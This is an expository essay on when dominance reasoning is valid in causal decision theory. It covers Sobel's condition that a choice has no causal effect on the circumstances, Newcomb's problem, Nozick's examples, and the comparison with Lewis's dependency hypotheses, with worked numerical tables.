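# Sobel on when dominance reasoning is valid in causal decision theory

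## What a dominance argument is and how it can go wrong

In decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, a dominance argument supports one act over another on the ground that the first turns out better whatever the circumstances. Suppose two free tickets pay out on the same coin toss. One pays $5 on heads and $3 on tails, and the other pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails. The first ticket pays more either way, so the argument is appealing because it settles the choice without any estimate of probabilities. But the same pattern of reasoning can also support plainly foolish choices, and philosophers disagree about when it is valid. In *Circumstances and dominance in a causal decision theory*, Jordan Howard Sobel (1985) distinguished valid from invalid uses by asking whether the choice has any causal effect on the circumstances.

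Decision theorists describe a choice in a few standard terms. The agent has several available acts. A circumstance, which many authors call a state, is a way the world might be, apart from the act chosen, that helps settle how the act turns out. A partition is a list of circumstances of which exactly one must hold. An act and a circumstance together fix an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent does the act:

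EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × u(A and S₁) + P(S₂ if A) × u(A and S₂) + …

The small word "if" has more than one reading here, and much of the dispute over dominance comes down to how to read it.

One act dominates another, relative to a partition of circumstances, if it has the better result in every one of them. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) gives a dominance principle on which, when one act leads to a better outcome than another in every possible state of affairs, an agent should take it. This version puts no condition on what the states may be.

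### The student and the exam

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a simple counterexample. A student is deciding whether to study for a test. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study.

Some numbers help to locate the mistake. Let passing be worth 10 and let studying cost 1.

| | He passes | He fails |
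|---|---|---|
| He studies | 9 | −1 |
| He does not study | 10 | 0 |

Not studying wins by 1 in each column, so it dominates. Now suppose that his chance of passing is 0.8 if he studies and 0.3 if he does not. The expected utilities are:

- Studying: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7
- Not studying: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3

The student has read the table correctly, but he has missed that studying makes passing, the left-hand column, much more likely. He compares passing after studying with passing without studying, as though he were already in one column or the other before deciding whether to study.

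If the two acts carried the same chance of passing, he would be right. With a common chance p, studying is worth 10p − 1 and not studying is worth 10p, so not studying is better by 1 whatever p is. In general, when every circumstance has the same probability under both acts, the dominant act's advantage in expected utility is a weighted average of its advantages in each circumstance. Those are all positive, so the average is too. This may not hold when the probabilities differ between the acts. Here studying has the higher expected utility if it raises the chance of passing by more than 0.1, and it raises it by 0.5.

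Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, trace how decision theory came to allow for this between Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey. Savage attached a single probability to each column of the table, so the probability could not vary with the row. Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), added a second table with the probability of each state given each act. He read "the probability of S if A" as an ordinary conditional probability, P(S | A), which is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. This reading gives the right numbers in the student's case.

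Jeffrey's apparatus also suggests repairing the dominance principle by restricting it to cases where the circumstances are probabilistically independent of the acts, meaning that each circumstance has the same probability conditional on every available act. The coin tickets meet this condition, since picking a ticket is no evidence about the toss. The student's argument does not, because the probability of the same circumstance is 0.8 conditional on one act and 0.3 conditional on the other.

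### Newcomb's problem

In his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", the philosopher Robert Nozick presented a case that puts this repair in doubt. According to Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, the physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem and a mutual friend passed it on to Nozick.

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before the choice, a predictor with an excellent record forecast what the agent would do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this, and nobody changes the contents afterwards.

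| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One line of argument treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the forecast. Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and let utility go up in step with dollars. The calculation, which Slate gives with the same figures, uses probabilities conditional on the act:

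- Only the opaque box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

On these figures, taking one box looks ninety times better. It still looks better whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, the point at which the two sums are equal, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

The rival argument is a dominance argument. The million is either already in the opaque box or not. If it is, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both. This reasoning does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. An agent can fully expect to get only $1,000 from taking both boxes and still think it the better choice, because taking only an empty opaque box would yield nothing.

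Readers tend to find one of these arguments obvious, but they disagree about which. Martin Gardner devoted his March 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick's reply to readers' letters. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 came from readers who favoured taking only the opaque box and 37 from readers who favoured taking both. The rest came from readers who proposed some form of cheating or rejected the problem as impossible or inconsistent.

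Nozick later argued that nobody has complete confidence in the reasoning that moves them in the original case. He varied the sum in the transparent box. Dominance favours taking both boxes even if that sum is one cent. The evidential calculation, with a predictor right 99% of the time, favours taking only the opaque box even if the sum is nearly $980,000. Nozick thought few people were comfortable with either result. He may well be right about people's confidence, but that does not show which argument contains the error.

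### Two kinds of independence

The repaired principle does not allow the argument for taking both boxes, because the presence of the million is not probabilistically independent of the act. Its probability is 0.99 conditional on taking one box and 0.01 conditional on taking both. Many of the letter writers made this objection. They could also point to a partition that is independent of the act, since "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" each have the same probability whether the agent takes one box or both.

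| | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates here, because this table divides up the possibilities differently, though the boxes are the same in both tables. If the agent may use dominance only when the circumstances are probabilistically independent of the acts, and must otherwise weigh outcomes by conditional probabilities, the agent should take one box.

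Nozick had stated this same rule in 1969 but rejected it because of a case he repeats in Gardner's column. A man does not know whether his father is S, who died of a painful inherited disease, or T, who did not carry the gene for it. He will die of the disease in his mid-thirties if S is his father, but not if T is. The gene also brings a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The son must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the gene. Should he choose baseball because that choice would be evidence that T is his father?

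Nozick called such reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice changes what he or anyone else has reason to believe about his parentage, but his parentage was settled decades ago. So a failure of probabilistic independence is not enough to defeat a dominance argument. Nozick proposes that whether an agent may rely on dominance depends on whether the acts influence the states. If they do not, the agent may rely on it even if the act is evidence about which state holds, and should ignore conditional probabilities that favor the dominated act.

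Nozick conceded in a note to the essay that the son's preference for academic life ought to be as good a sign of the gene as the choice itself, so choosing baseball against his own inclination would not reassure him. He also warned that a clear case does not settle a hard one merely by resembling it. Whoever offers the parallel must explain why the hard case seems less clear, without bringing in anything that might justify a different decision. The example still works against the repaired rule, provided that in some version of it the act is evidence for a fixed fact the agent cares about.

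Brad Armendt's *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* (1986) gives a numerical version. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless and that a single gene disposes people both to smoke and to get cancer. The pleasure of smoking this cigarette is worth 2, and cancer is worth −1,000. The agent's probability of getting cancer is 0.74 conditional on smoking and 0.26 conditional on refraining. Weighting by these conditional probabilities gives smoking a value of about −738 and refraining about −260, so the agent gives up the cigarette. But the agent believes that refraining does nothing to prevent cancer and is only evidence of not having the gene.

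A circumstance can be causally independent of a choice without being probabilistically independent of it. It is causally independent when it would hold, or fail to hold, in the same way whichever available act the agent did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where one toss landing heads is evidence that the next will too but has no influence on it. In the exam case, passing depends both causally and probabilistically on studying, so requiring either kind of independence blocks the student's argument. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the choice but probabilistically dependent on it. A theorist who wants to restrict dominance therefore has to say which kind of independence is required, because requiring causal independence allows the argument for taking both boxes and requiring probabilistic independence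 blocks it.

An act can also influence a circumstance even though the two are probabilistically independent. Nozick later acknowledged that he had overlooked this possibility in 1969 and credited Allan Gibbard and William Harper with an example of it. Neither probabilistic nor causal independence, then, guarantees the other.

Expected utility theory is divided in the same way. Evidential decision theory says to weight results by their probability conditional on the act, so that the act also counts as evidence, while causal decision theory says to weight them by how likely the act would be to bring them about. The two theories agree about the student because studying does raise his chance of passing, and the values stay at 7 and 3.

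In Newcomb's problem they part. Let x be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Since the choice has no effect on the contents, a causal decision theorist uses the same x for both acts:

- Only the opaque box: x × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: x × $1,001,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000 = x × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher for every value of x, the same margin as in each column of the first Newcomb table. So on the causal reading of "if", expected utility and dominance no longer conflict, and the agent does not need to know how probable the million is. This argument will not persuade an evidential decision theorist, who rejects using the same x for both acts.

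Nozick did not build a causal decision theory in 1969. He used "influence" and "affect" more or less interchangeably without explaining them, and he expected closer work to show that his quick statements about them were not strictly correct. Others took up that work in the following decade. Armendt counts four versions of causal decision theory: those of Gibbard and Harper, Brian Skyrms, David Lewis and Sobel.

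Sobel taught philosophy at the University of Toronto from 1969 until he retired in 1997. His version of causal decision theory circulated in an unpublished 1978 manuscript, *Probability, Chance and Choice*, which he revised in 1979. In the 1985 paper, he returned to dominance reasoning, the simpler form of reasoning that had caused the trouble. He asked which circumstances an agent must list before they can choose an act just because it does better in all of them.

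## Sobel's condition: circumstances the choice cannot affect

To test whether a circumstance is causally independent of a choice, an agent needs a definition of causal independence. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, built one from conditionals of the form "if the agent did A, S would hold". They thought that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. Robert Stalnaker had already suggested, in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, using the probabilities of such conditionals to calculate expected utility. Gibbard and Harper developed the idea into a theory:

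U(A) = P(if A, O₁) × D(O₁) + P(if A, O₂) × D(O₂) + …

O₁, O₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, D is their desirability, and "if A, O₁" is short for "if the agent did A, O₁ would result". The weights are the probabilities of these conditionals, which can differ greatly from conditional probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, the probability of the million conditional on taking one box is 0.99. But on this theory, the probability that the million would be there if the agent took one box is the same as the probability that it is there, because taking a box does not put money in it.

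Gibbard and Harper call a state S causally independent of the choice between A and B when "if A, S" and "if B, S" are either both true or both false. Dorst (2013) points out in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that they offer this as a definition and do not argue for it.

Their formula also assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would have. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow shows how the formula can fail without this assumption. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays back $1 if a coin lands heads. If the toss is a matter of chance, it may be that neither "if I bet, I would lose $99" nor "if I bet, I would lose $100" is true. Both conditionals then have probability zero, so the formula gives this terrible bet a utility of 0, the same as declining it.

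### Sobel's definition of expected utility

Sobel's theory allows for chance. It begins with a special conditional, which he called "causal" or "practical". Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, takes the definition from Sobel's papers of 1986 and 1989. "If A, B" is true in either of two situations:

- B is the case and would remain the case if the agent did A.
- B is not the case, but would come about as a causal consequence of A if the agent did A.

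Suppose the million is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes would leave it there, so "if I took both, the million would be there" is true. If the box is empty, taking it alone would not cause a million dollars to appear, so "if I took only the opaque box, the million would be there" is false. (Schwarz objects that the causal requirement is either redundant or distorts the sums.)

To deal with chance, Sobel used a weaker conditional of the form "if the agent did A, it might, with a chance of x, be the case that C." When x is 1, C would hold, and when x is 0, it would not. In the coin bet, the chances of losing $99 and of losing $100 are each one half, so the bet is worth −$99.50.

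Sobel applied these conditionals to whole possible worlds, meaning complete ways for things to be. Let v(w) be the value of world w to the agent. The utility of doing A in w is an average of the values of the worlds that might result:

U(A, w) = the sum, over worlds w′, of (the chance that w′ would result if the agent did A in w) × v(w′)

The agent does not know which world is actual, so the expected utility of A averages these figures, using the agent's probabilities:

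U(A) = the sum, over worlds w, of P(w) × U(A, w)

Philosophers call the underlying operation imaging. To suppose A, the agent moves the probability of each world to the worlds that would result from doing A there. Conditioning on A instead discards the worlds where the agent does not do A and scales up the probabilities of the rest. So when the agent supposes taking both boxes, imaging leaves the probability of a full box unchanged, while conditioning cuts it to 0.01.

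Lewis's version of causal decision theory weights outcomes by the probabilities of hypotheses about what depends on the agent's choice. Gallow proves that Lewis's theory and Sobel's give every act the same expected utility under certain assumptions. The main one is that, for each act, there is a fact about what the chances would be if the agent did it. Sobel thought the two theories did not differ greatly.

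### Why the restriction works

Sobel allows a dominance argument only when the choice has no causal effect on the circumstances in the partition. Such arguments are valid because of how he defines expected utility. The proof has three steps, and only the first holds for every partition.

**Step 1.** Take any partition and group the worlds by which circumstance holds in them. Regrouping the terms of a sum does not change the total, so

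U(A) = P(S₁) × U(A given S₁) + P(S₂) × U(A given S₂) + …

where U(A given S) is the average of U(A, w) over the worlds in which S holds, weighted by their probabilities given S. The weights P(S₁), P(S₂) and so on do not mention the act, so they are the same for every act.

**Step 2.** Suppose S is causally independent of the choice, and take any world w in which S holds. The agent does one of the available acts in w, say B. Supposing that the agent does what they already do in w changes nothing, so "if B, S" is true in w. By causal independence, "if A, S" is also true in w. Doing A in w can therefore lead only to worlds in which A and S both hold.

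**Step 3.** Suppose also that all the worlds where A and S both hold have the same value. That value is the entry in the table for A and S, and by step 2 it is also U(A given S). The same goes for every other act and circumstance, so

U(A) − U(B) = P(S₁) × (entry for A and S₁ − entry for B and S₁) + P(S₂) × (entry for A and S₂ − entry for B and S₂) + …

If A dominates B, every difference in brackets is positive. Some circumstance must have a positive probability, so A has the higher expected utility. The agent can see this without knowing any of the probabilities.

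Sobel (1991), in *Analyses of Expected Utilities in a Causal Decision Theory*, proved two theorems about an act's utility. The first holds for partitions generally and breaks down the act's utility into its utilities conditional on circumstances. The second holds only for a certain kind of partition and uses the utilities of the act in conjunction with circumstances, which are what a decision table lists. Sobel thought the second theorem was more useful in applications such as Newcomb's problem, and that the first had considerable theoretical importance.

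The argument against studying for the exam fails at step 2. To match the earlier figures, suppose the probability is 0.3 that the student would pass either way, 0.5 that he would pass only by studying, and 0.2 that he would fail either way, and that he is as likely to study as not in each case. In some of the worlds where he passes, he passes only because he studies. Not studying in those worlds would lead to failure, which is worth 0, not the 10 given in the table. Averaged over all the worlds where he passes, not studying is worth about 5.5 and studying 9. Over the worlds where he fails, not studying is worth 0 and studying about 4.6. With these corrected entries, studying is better in both columns.

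The second step is less secure when chance events are still to come. Suppose an agent picks one of the two coin tickets, and the coin, tossed afterwards, lands heads. Perhaps we can say only that, if he had picked the other ticket, heads would have had a chance of one half. The step then fails, because picking the other ticket might have led to a world with tails. In such cases one can even dispute the assumption that supposing the actual act changes nothing. Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago* (2009), written for a volume in Sobel's honour, defends "centered" chances, which depend partly on what happens after the choice. If the agent's act in fact leads to disaster through some freak event, the centered chance of that event, given the act, is 1, however improbable the event was beforehand.

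We can compare the tickets without settling this. If heads would have the same chance whichever ticket the agent picked, both rows of the table get the same weights, and the better ticket still has the higher expected utility. So Gibbard and Harper's condition, that the two conditionals agree in truth value, is enough for a valid dominance argument but is stricter than necessary.

### Both boxes, on either table

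In Newcomb's problem, the choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box, so Sobel's condition is met. The proof therefore supports the earlier result that taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking only the opaque box, whatever the probability p that it contains the million.

The conclusion holds even if utility is not proportional to dollars. In Dorst's illustration of the argument, the desirabilities of $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 are 0, 10, 100 and 101. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth 100p and taking both is worth 101p + 10(1 − p). Taking both is therefore better by 10 − 9p, which falls from 10 when the box is certainly empty to 1 when it is certainly full.

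The table with columns for "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" contains no dominant act. Its columns also fail the causal test. If the predictor forecast one box and the agent takes one box, the forecast is right, but it would have been wrong if the agent had taken both. The probability that the forecast would be right is therefore p if the agent takes one box and 1 − p if the agent takes both:

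- Only the opaque box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0
- Both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000 + p × $1,001,000

The difference is again $1,000. A causal decision theorist can use this table as long as the weights change with the act. The one-boxer's calculation gives "the predictor is right" a probability of 0.99 in both rows. That is correct as a conditional probability, but the forecast has already been made, so the agent's choice determines whether it is right.

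The agent must also be sure that the choice does not affect the circumstances. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz accepts the student's table only for someone who is certain that studying does not change the odds of passing. Certainty also matters in Newcomb's problem because the sums are so unequal. Let e be the agent's probability that the choice controls the contents, so that taking one box would fill the opaque box and taking both would empty it. Taking one box then has an expected advantage of e × $999,000 − (1 − e) × $1,000, which is positive once e is above 0.001. By stipulation there is no such influence, so e should be zero, but someone who imagines facing a real predictor may not fully believe that.

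Sobel came to see the dominance of taking both boxes as a side issue. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) argues that what matters is the conflict between the recommendations of causal and evidential decision theory, which can arise where no act dominates. In his example, a man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He is also nearly sure that the screen flashes a subliminal advertisement when and only when there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby only if the advertisement influences him. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn. Going is better if there is some and staying is better if there is none, so neither act dominates. Evidential decision theory tells him to go. Sobel thinks he should plainly stay in his seat, since he is nearly sure there is no popcorn and going would not change whether there is any.

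### The backtracking objection

The calculation for Newcomb's problem assumes that if the million is in the box, it would still be there if the agent took both boxes, but English conditionals don't have to be read that way. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. We would naturally say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Philosophers call this a backtracking reading because a change in a later event implies a change in an earlier one.

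On a backtracking reading, the contents of the opaque box do vary with the choice. If an agent who took one box had taken both, the predictor would have foreseen that and left the opaque box empty. Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, used conditionals of this kind to defend taking one box. This objection is a particular problem for Gibbard and Harper's theory, because they define causal independence by such conditionals.

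Dorst asks why the agent should be so confident that the predictor will be right. He thinks the natural explanation is that the predictor is right in nearly all the nearby possible worlds where the agent faces this choice, whichever act the agent does there. On the standard account of counterfactuals, "if the agent took both, S would hold" is true when S holds in the nearest worlds where the agent takes both. In those worlds, the predictor has foreseen this choice, so the box is empty. In the nearest worlds where the agent takes one box, the box is full. For a perfectly reliable predictor, Gibbard and Harper's own formula then gives taking one box a utility of 100 and taking both a utility of 10.

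Dorst concedes that his case for this interpretation is largely intuitive. He says that an agent who thought the predictor was often wrong in nearby worlds could hardly be confident that the predictor was right in this one. This assumes that the worlds the agent considers likely are largely the same as those relevant to the conditional, which a causal decision theorist can deny. To evaluate "if I took both", the theorist holds the past fixed, including the forecast, and changes only the act. The resulting world may contain a mistaken forecast, and the agent may think such a world is very unlikely to be actual, but it can still be the right world for evaluating what taking both would do.

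Dorst also argues directly against the definition. Suppose today is his only chance ever to visit the zoo, and consider the claim that a year ago he was one year away from going to the zoo. This claim would be true if he went today and false if he did not, so by Gibbard and Harper's definition it is not causally independent of his choice. Yet nothing he does today can cause a fact about last year. The example shows that counterfactual dependence is not always causal, but it does less damage to the use of the definition in dominance arguments. The claim about last year, unlike the contents of a box, already includes today's act, so it should not be a column in the table anyway, and the definition errs on the side of caution by excluding it.

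Causalists usually reply by specifying which conditional their theory uses. Gallow reports that Brian Skyrms distrusted ordinary subjunctive conditionals because they are ambiguous, and defined his own to hold fixed whatever the agent cannot influence. Sobel's practical conditional works similarly. If the box is full, it stays full when the agent supposes taking both boxes, and if it is empty, the choice would have to cause the million to arrive. *Two-boxing is irrational* accepts that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate their conditional in this way.

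I think this reply answers the charge that the theory, by its own standards, recommends taking only one box, but stipulating a conditional cannot show that agents ought to choose by it.

Someone who takes one box can agree that taking both has higher utility in Sobel's sense and still ask why they should therefore take both.

Determinism makes the stipulation harder to carry out. Suppose the past and the laws of nature fix what the agent will do, and the predictor works out the choice from them. Then no world has the same past and laws but a different choice. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) points out that standard theories of counterfactuals must therefore give up one of two plausible claims: that a different choice would not have involved a violation of the laws, or that it would not have involved different initial conditions. Both claims seem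 true if one holds fixed whatever the choice does not cause. Gallow proposes an account of counterfactuals that keeps both.

### Predictors who are never wrong

Some philosophers who would take both boxes from a fairly good predictor think that a perfect one changes the problem. They say that if the forecast is certain to be right, the choice is simply between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Sobel discussed such cases in *Infallible predictors* (1988), reprinted in his book *Taking Chances* (1994). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues in the book's fifth chapter that certainty does not change the character of the problem. An agent who takes one box is certain to get the million, but would still have done better by taking both.

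Sobel's definition of expected utility gives the same result. With a perfect predictor, the agent gives no probability to a world in which someone takes both boxes and finds the million. But when the agent supposes taking both, imaging moves probability p to that world, where p is the probability that the box is full. The $1,001,000 outcome therefore contributes to the utility of taking both, even though the agent is certain it will not happen. Causal decision theorists count this outcome because a person who took one box would have received $1,000 more by taking both, though one-boxers may find this absurd.

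Gibbard and Harper, as *Two-boxing is irrational* reports, call a predictor "infallible" if it in fact always predicts correctly. Such a predictor would still have been wrong if the agent had acted differently, so the dominance argument is unaffected. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) links the case for taking one box to the view that God's knowledge depends on the future events He foreknows, so that His past beliefs would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. On that view the contents of the boxes fail Gibbard and Harper's test. They could still pass Sobel's, which requires that the choice not causally affect them, unless the choice also caused the earlier belief.

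*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* supports Sobel on the narrower point about certainty, arguing that it is irrational to treat a predictor who is certain to be correct as a special case, and that doing so reflects a well-documented cognitive illusion. This conclusion does not favour either side, since someone who would take one box when the predictor is perfect could also use it to defend taking one box when the predictor is right 99% of the time.

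Sobel also did not think there is always a rational solution when an agent believes someone has already predicted their choice. In *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will*, John Martin Fischer contrasts Newcomb's problem with the Samarra Problem. Sobel thought the first has a rational solution but the second has none, because no choice in it would survive reflection. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes does survive reflection, since it still looks better to an agent who has become sure of choosing it.

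## Choosing circumstances in enough detail: Sobel and Lewis

A dominance argument can go wrong even when the choice has no effect on the circumstances. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem divides the possibilities by whether it is raining in Lisbon. Taking a box does not change the weather there and is no evidence about it, so rain is independent of the choice both causally and probabilistically. To fill in the table, the agent needs a figure for taking one box while it rains. An obvious candidate is the average payoff given that act and that weather, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

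| | Rain in Lisbon | No rain in Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Now taking one box dominates. But when the agent divides the possibilities by what is in the opaque box, taking both dominates, and the choice affects neither the contents nor the rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that dominance settles a problem if it applies to at least one accurate representation of the problem. The rain table shows that an accurate representation has to be more than a complete list of causally independent circumstances, because otherwise dominance would support both choices here.

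Sobel's validity proof assumes in its third step that all the worlds where a given act and circumstance both hold have the same value. This assumption fails when the act is taking one box and the circumstance is rain, because some of those worlds are worth $1,000,000 and others are worth nothing. Averaging their values by their probability given the act treats the choice as evidence about the contents, which is what causal decision theorists want to exclude.

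Some coarse tables give the correct values. If the student divides the possibilities by the weather in Lisbon, studying is correctly valued at 7 and not studying at 3 in both columns. Studying is associated with passing because it helps him pass, so the evidential and causal averages are the same here. They differ when the act is evidence for something that matters, varies within a cell, and is outside the agent's influence.

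### Two ways to repair the table

One remedy is to keep the rain columns but replace the evidential average in each entry with the causal expected utility of the act given the circumstance. Let x be the probability that the opaque box is full, given rain. In the rain column, the entry for taking one box is x × $1,000,000, and the entry for taking both is x × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 in the rain column, and the same holds in the dry column.

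The encyclopedia entry describes a person considering a bet that Jefferson City is the capital of Missouri, who wonders how the bet would turn out given that the capital is St. Louis. "Given" here means that he supposes the capital is St. Louis as he would if he learned it. He supposes the bet as something he might do, and considers what would follow. Likewise, an agent filling in the rain column first updates on rain, then supposes the act by imaging.

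With entries of this kind, any partition gives the correct total. This is the unrestricted theorem of the two in Sobel's 1991 paper, which draws on his "Partition-Theorems for Causal Decision Theories" (1989). But the agent must then calculate a causal expected utility for every cell, which is work that a dominance argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

The other remedy is to divide the columns until nothing that matters varies within a cell:

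| | Rain, box full | Rain, box empty | Dry, box full | Dry, box empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both is better by $1,000 in all four columns, and the weather no longer affects the comparison. Each entry is now the plain utility of an act together with a circumstance, as in Sobel's restricted theorem. The validity proof shows that a partition is suitable for this if the choice does not affect its circumstances and each cell is uniform in value.

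Uniform cells are not enough. Suppose an agent must choose between two free tickets for a $10 prize, one with a 90% chance of winning and the other with a 10% chance. If the columns are "I win" and "I lose", both rows contain $10 and $0, so using a single probability for each column gives the tickets the same expected utility. According to the encyclopedia, Lewis made the general point that if each circumstance contains only worlds of equal utility, this calculation gives every act the same expected utility.

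Uniformity is not strictly necessary either. If Newcomb's predictor were right only half the time, the evidential averages in the rain table would be $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, so the coarse table would correctly favour taking both boxes by the correct margin, $1,000.

Joyce's *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2000) observes that Savage's formula, which gives each column a single probability, is sure to be correct only for "grand world" decisions, where the act and the state together settle everything the agent cares about. People face "small world" decisions, with coarse and incomplete lists of possibilities. Joyce therefore thinks that any acceptable theory must give an act the same expected utility however one partitions the possibilities. Jeffrey's evidential formula does this. It gives taking one box a value of $990,000 whether the columns concern rain, the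 contents of the box or the predictor's success. But a causal decision theorist thinks this figure is wrong in all three tables, so consistency across tables cannot be the only test.

### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

David Lewis, in his 1981 paper "Causal Decision Theory", gave a general recipe for a suitable partition. Its members are dependency hypotheses. Each is a maximally specific proposition about how the things the agent cares about depend, and do not depend, causally on the present choice. If K₁, K₂ and so on are the dependency hypotheses, then

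U(A) = P(K₁) × V(A and K₁) + P(K₂) × V(A and K₂) + …

where V(A and K) is the average value of the worlds in which A and K both hold, weighted by their probability given A and K.

Two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. On one, taking the opaque box alone would yield $1,000,000 and taking both would yield $1,001,000. On the other, the payoffs would be $0 and $1,000 respectively. These hypotheses correspond to a full box and an empty box, so Lewis's recipe gives the division by contents again. Rain in Lisbon leaves open how the payoff depends on the choice, so it is not a dependency hypothesis. Gallow reserves the term "causal dominance" for dominance across a partition of dependency hypotheses, so taking one box dominates across the rain partition but does not causally dominate.

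For the student, the hypotheses concern how passing depends on studying:

| | He would pass either way (0.3) | He would pass only by studying (0.5) | He would fail either way (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He studies | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| He does not study | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Studying is worse by 1 in the outer columns and better by 9 in the middle one, so the apparent dominance has gone. The totals are:

- Studying: 0.3 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7
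- Not studying: 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 3

With two acts and two possible results, there are four patterns of dependence. The missing one is that he would pass if he didn't study but fail if he did, perhaps because studying late would make him sleep through the exam. This pattern has zero probability in the figures.

Studying affects whether he passes, but it does not affect which of these hypotheses is true. If he would pass only by studying, that is true of him whether or not he studies. The columns can therefore have fixed probabilities, which they could not if they were "he passes" and "he fails". Lewis called his hypotheses act-independent in a causal sense, though not necessarily in a probabilistic one. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the choice does not affect what is in the box, but it is evidence about what is there.

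Lewis did not think there was always a fact about what result an act would have, so he allowed hypotheses about chances. The student might be sure that his chance of passing would be 0.8 if he studied and 0.3 if he did not. Then there is only one hypothesis, and its column has 7 for studying and 3 for not studying. Studying formally dominates, but this does not help him, because he had to do the full expected utility calculation to fill in the cells.

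Lewis's entries are evidential averages, like those that caused the trouble in the rain table. They cause no trouble here because a dependency hypothesis settles the chances of each result for each act. Once the agent assumes that the box is full, the choice of boxes is no longer evidence about anything relevant. Joyce concludes more broadly that Jeffrey's theory fails as an account of choice but remains indispensable as an account of desire, and that causal decision theory has to build on it.

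Gallow proves that splitting the hypotheses further by irrelevant details, such as the weather, doesn't change any act's utility if two conditions hold. Each finer hypothesis must still determine the chances for every act, and the agent's probabilities given an act and a hypothesis must match those chances. An agent with a trustworthy crystal ball would violate the second condition, because the ball would provide evidence about how a coin will land beyond what the coin's chances provide. Gallow uses this result to explain why Lewis agrees with Brian Skyrms, who described the hypotheses differently, as full specifications of the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence.

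### When Lewis and Sobel agree

Sobel needed no special partition for his basic definition, since he averaged over whole worlds. The agreement that Gallow proves between the two theories depends on four conditions:

- For every act, there is a fact about what the chances would be if the agent did it.
- Imaging on an act distributes probability according to those chances.
- Each dependency hypothesis states, for every act, what the chances would be.
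- Given an act and a hypothesis, the agent's probabilities match the chances that the hypothesis states.

The two sums are equal because they have the same terms. If K is true and the agent supposes doing A, the resulting chances all fall on worlds where K is still true. Imaging on A therefore moves no probability between hypotheses, and each keeps its original weight, P(K). Within K, imaging spreads that weight over worlds in proportion to their chances. By the last condition, those chances equal the probabilities of the worlds given A and K, which are the weights Lewis uses in V(A and K).

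Lewis regarded the remaining disagreements among causal decision theorists as "small matters" compared with what they shared. Armendt agrees that the theories are very much alike in spirit but considers the differences philosophically significant.

One difference between the two formulas appears in the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent is certain that the predictor will be right. The probability of taking both boxes and finding the million is then zero, so calculating V(both boxes and full) requires division by zero, and Lewis's formula gives no answer. Sobel's formula still gives one because it uses imaging instead of conditioning. Lewis did not see this as a problem, because he thought that no rational agent would be so certain and that even a very small probability keeps his formula defined. His reply is reasonable for any predictor one might actually meet.

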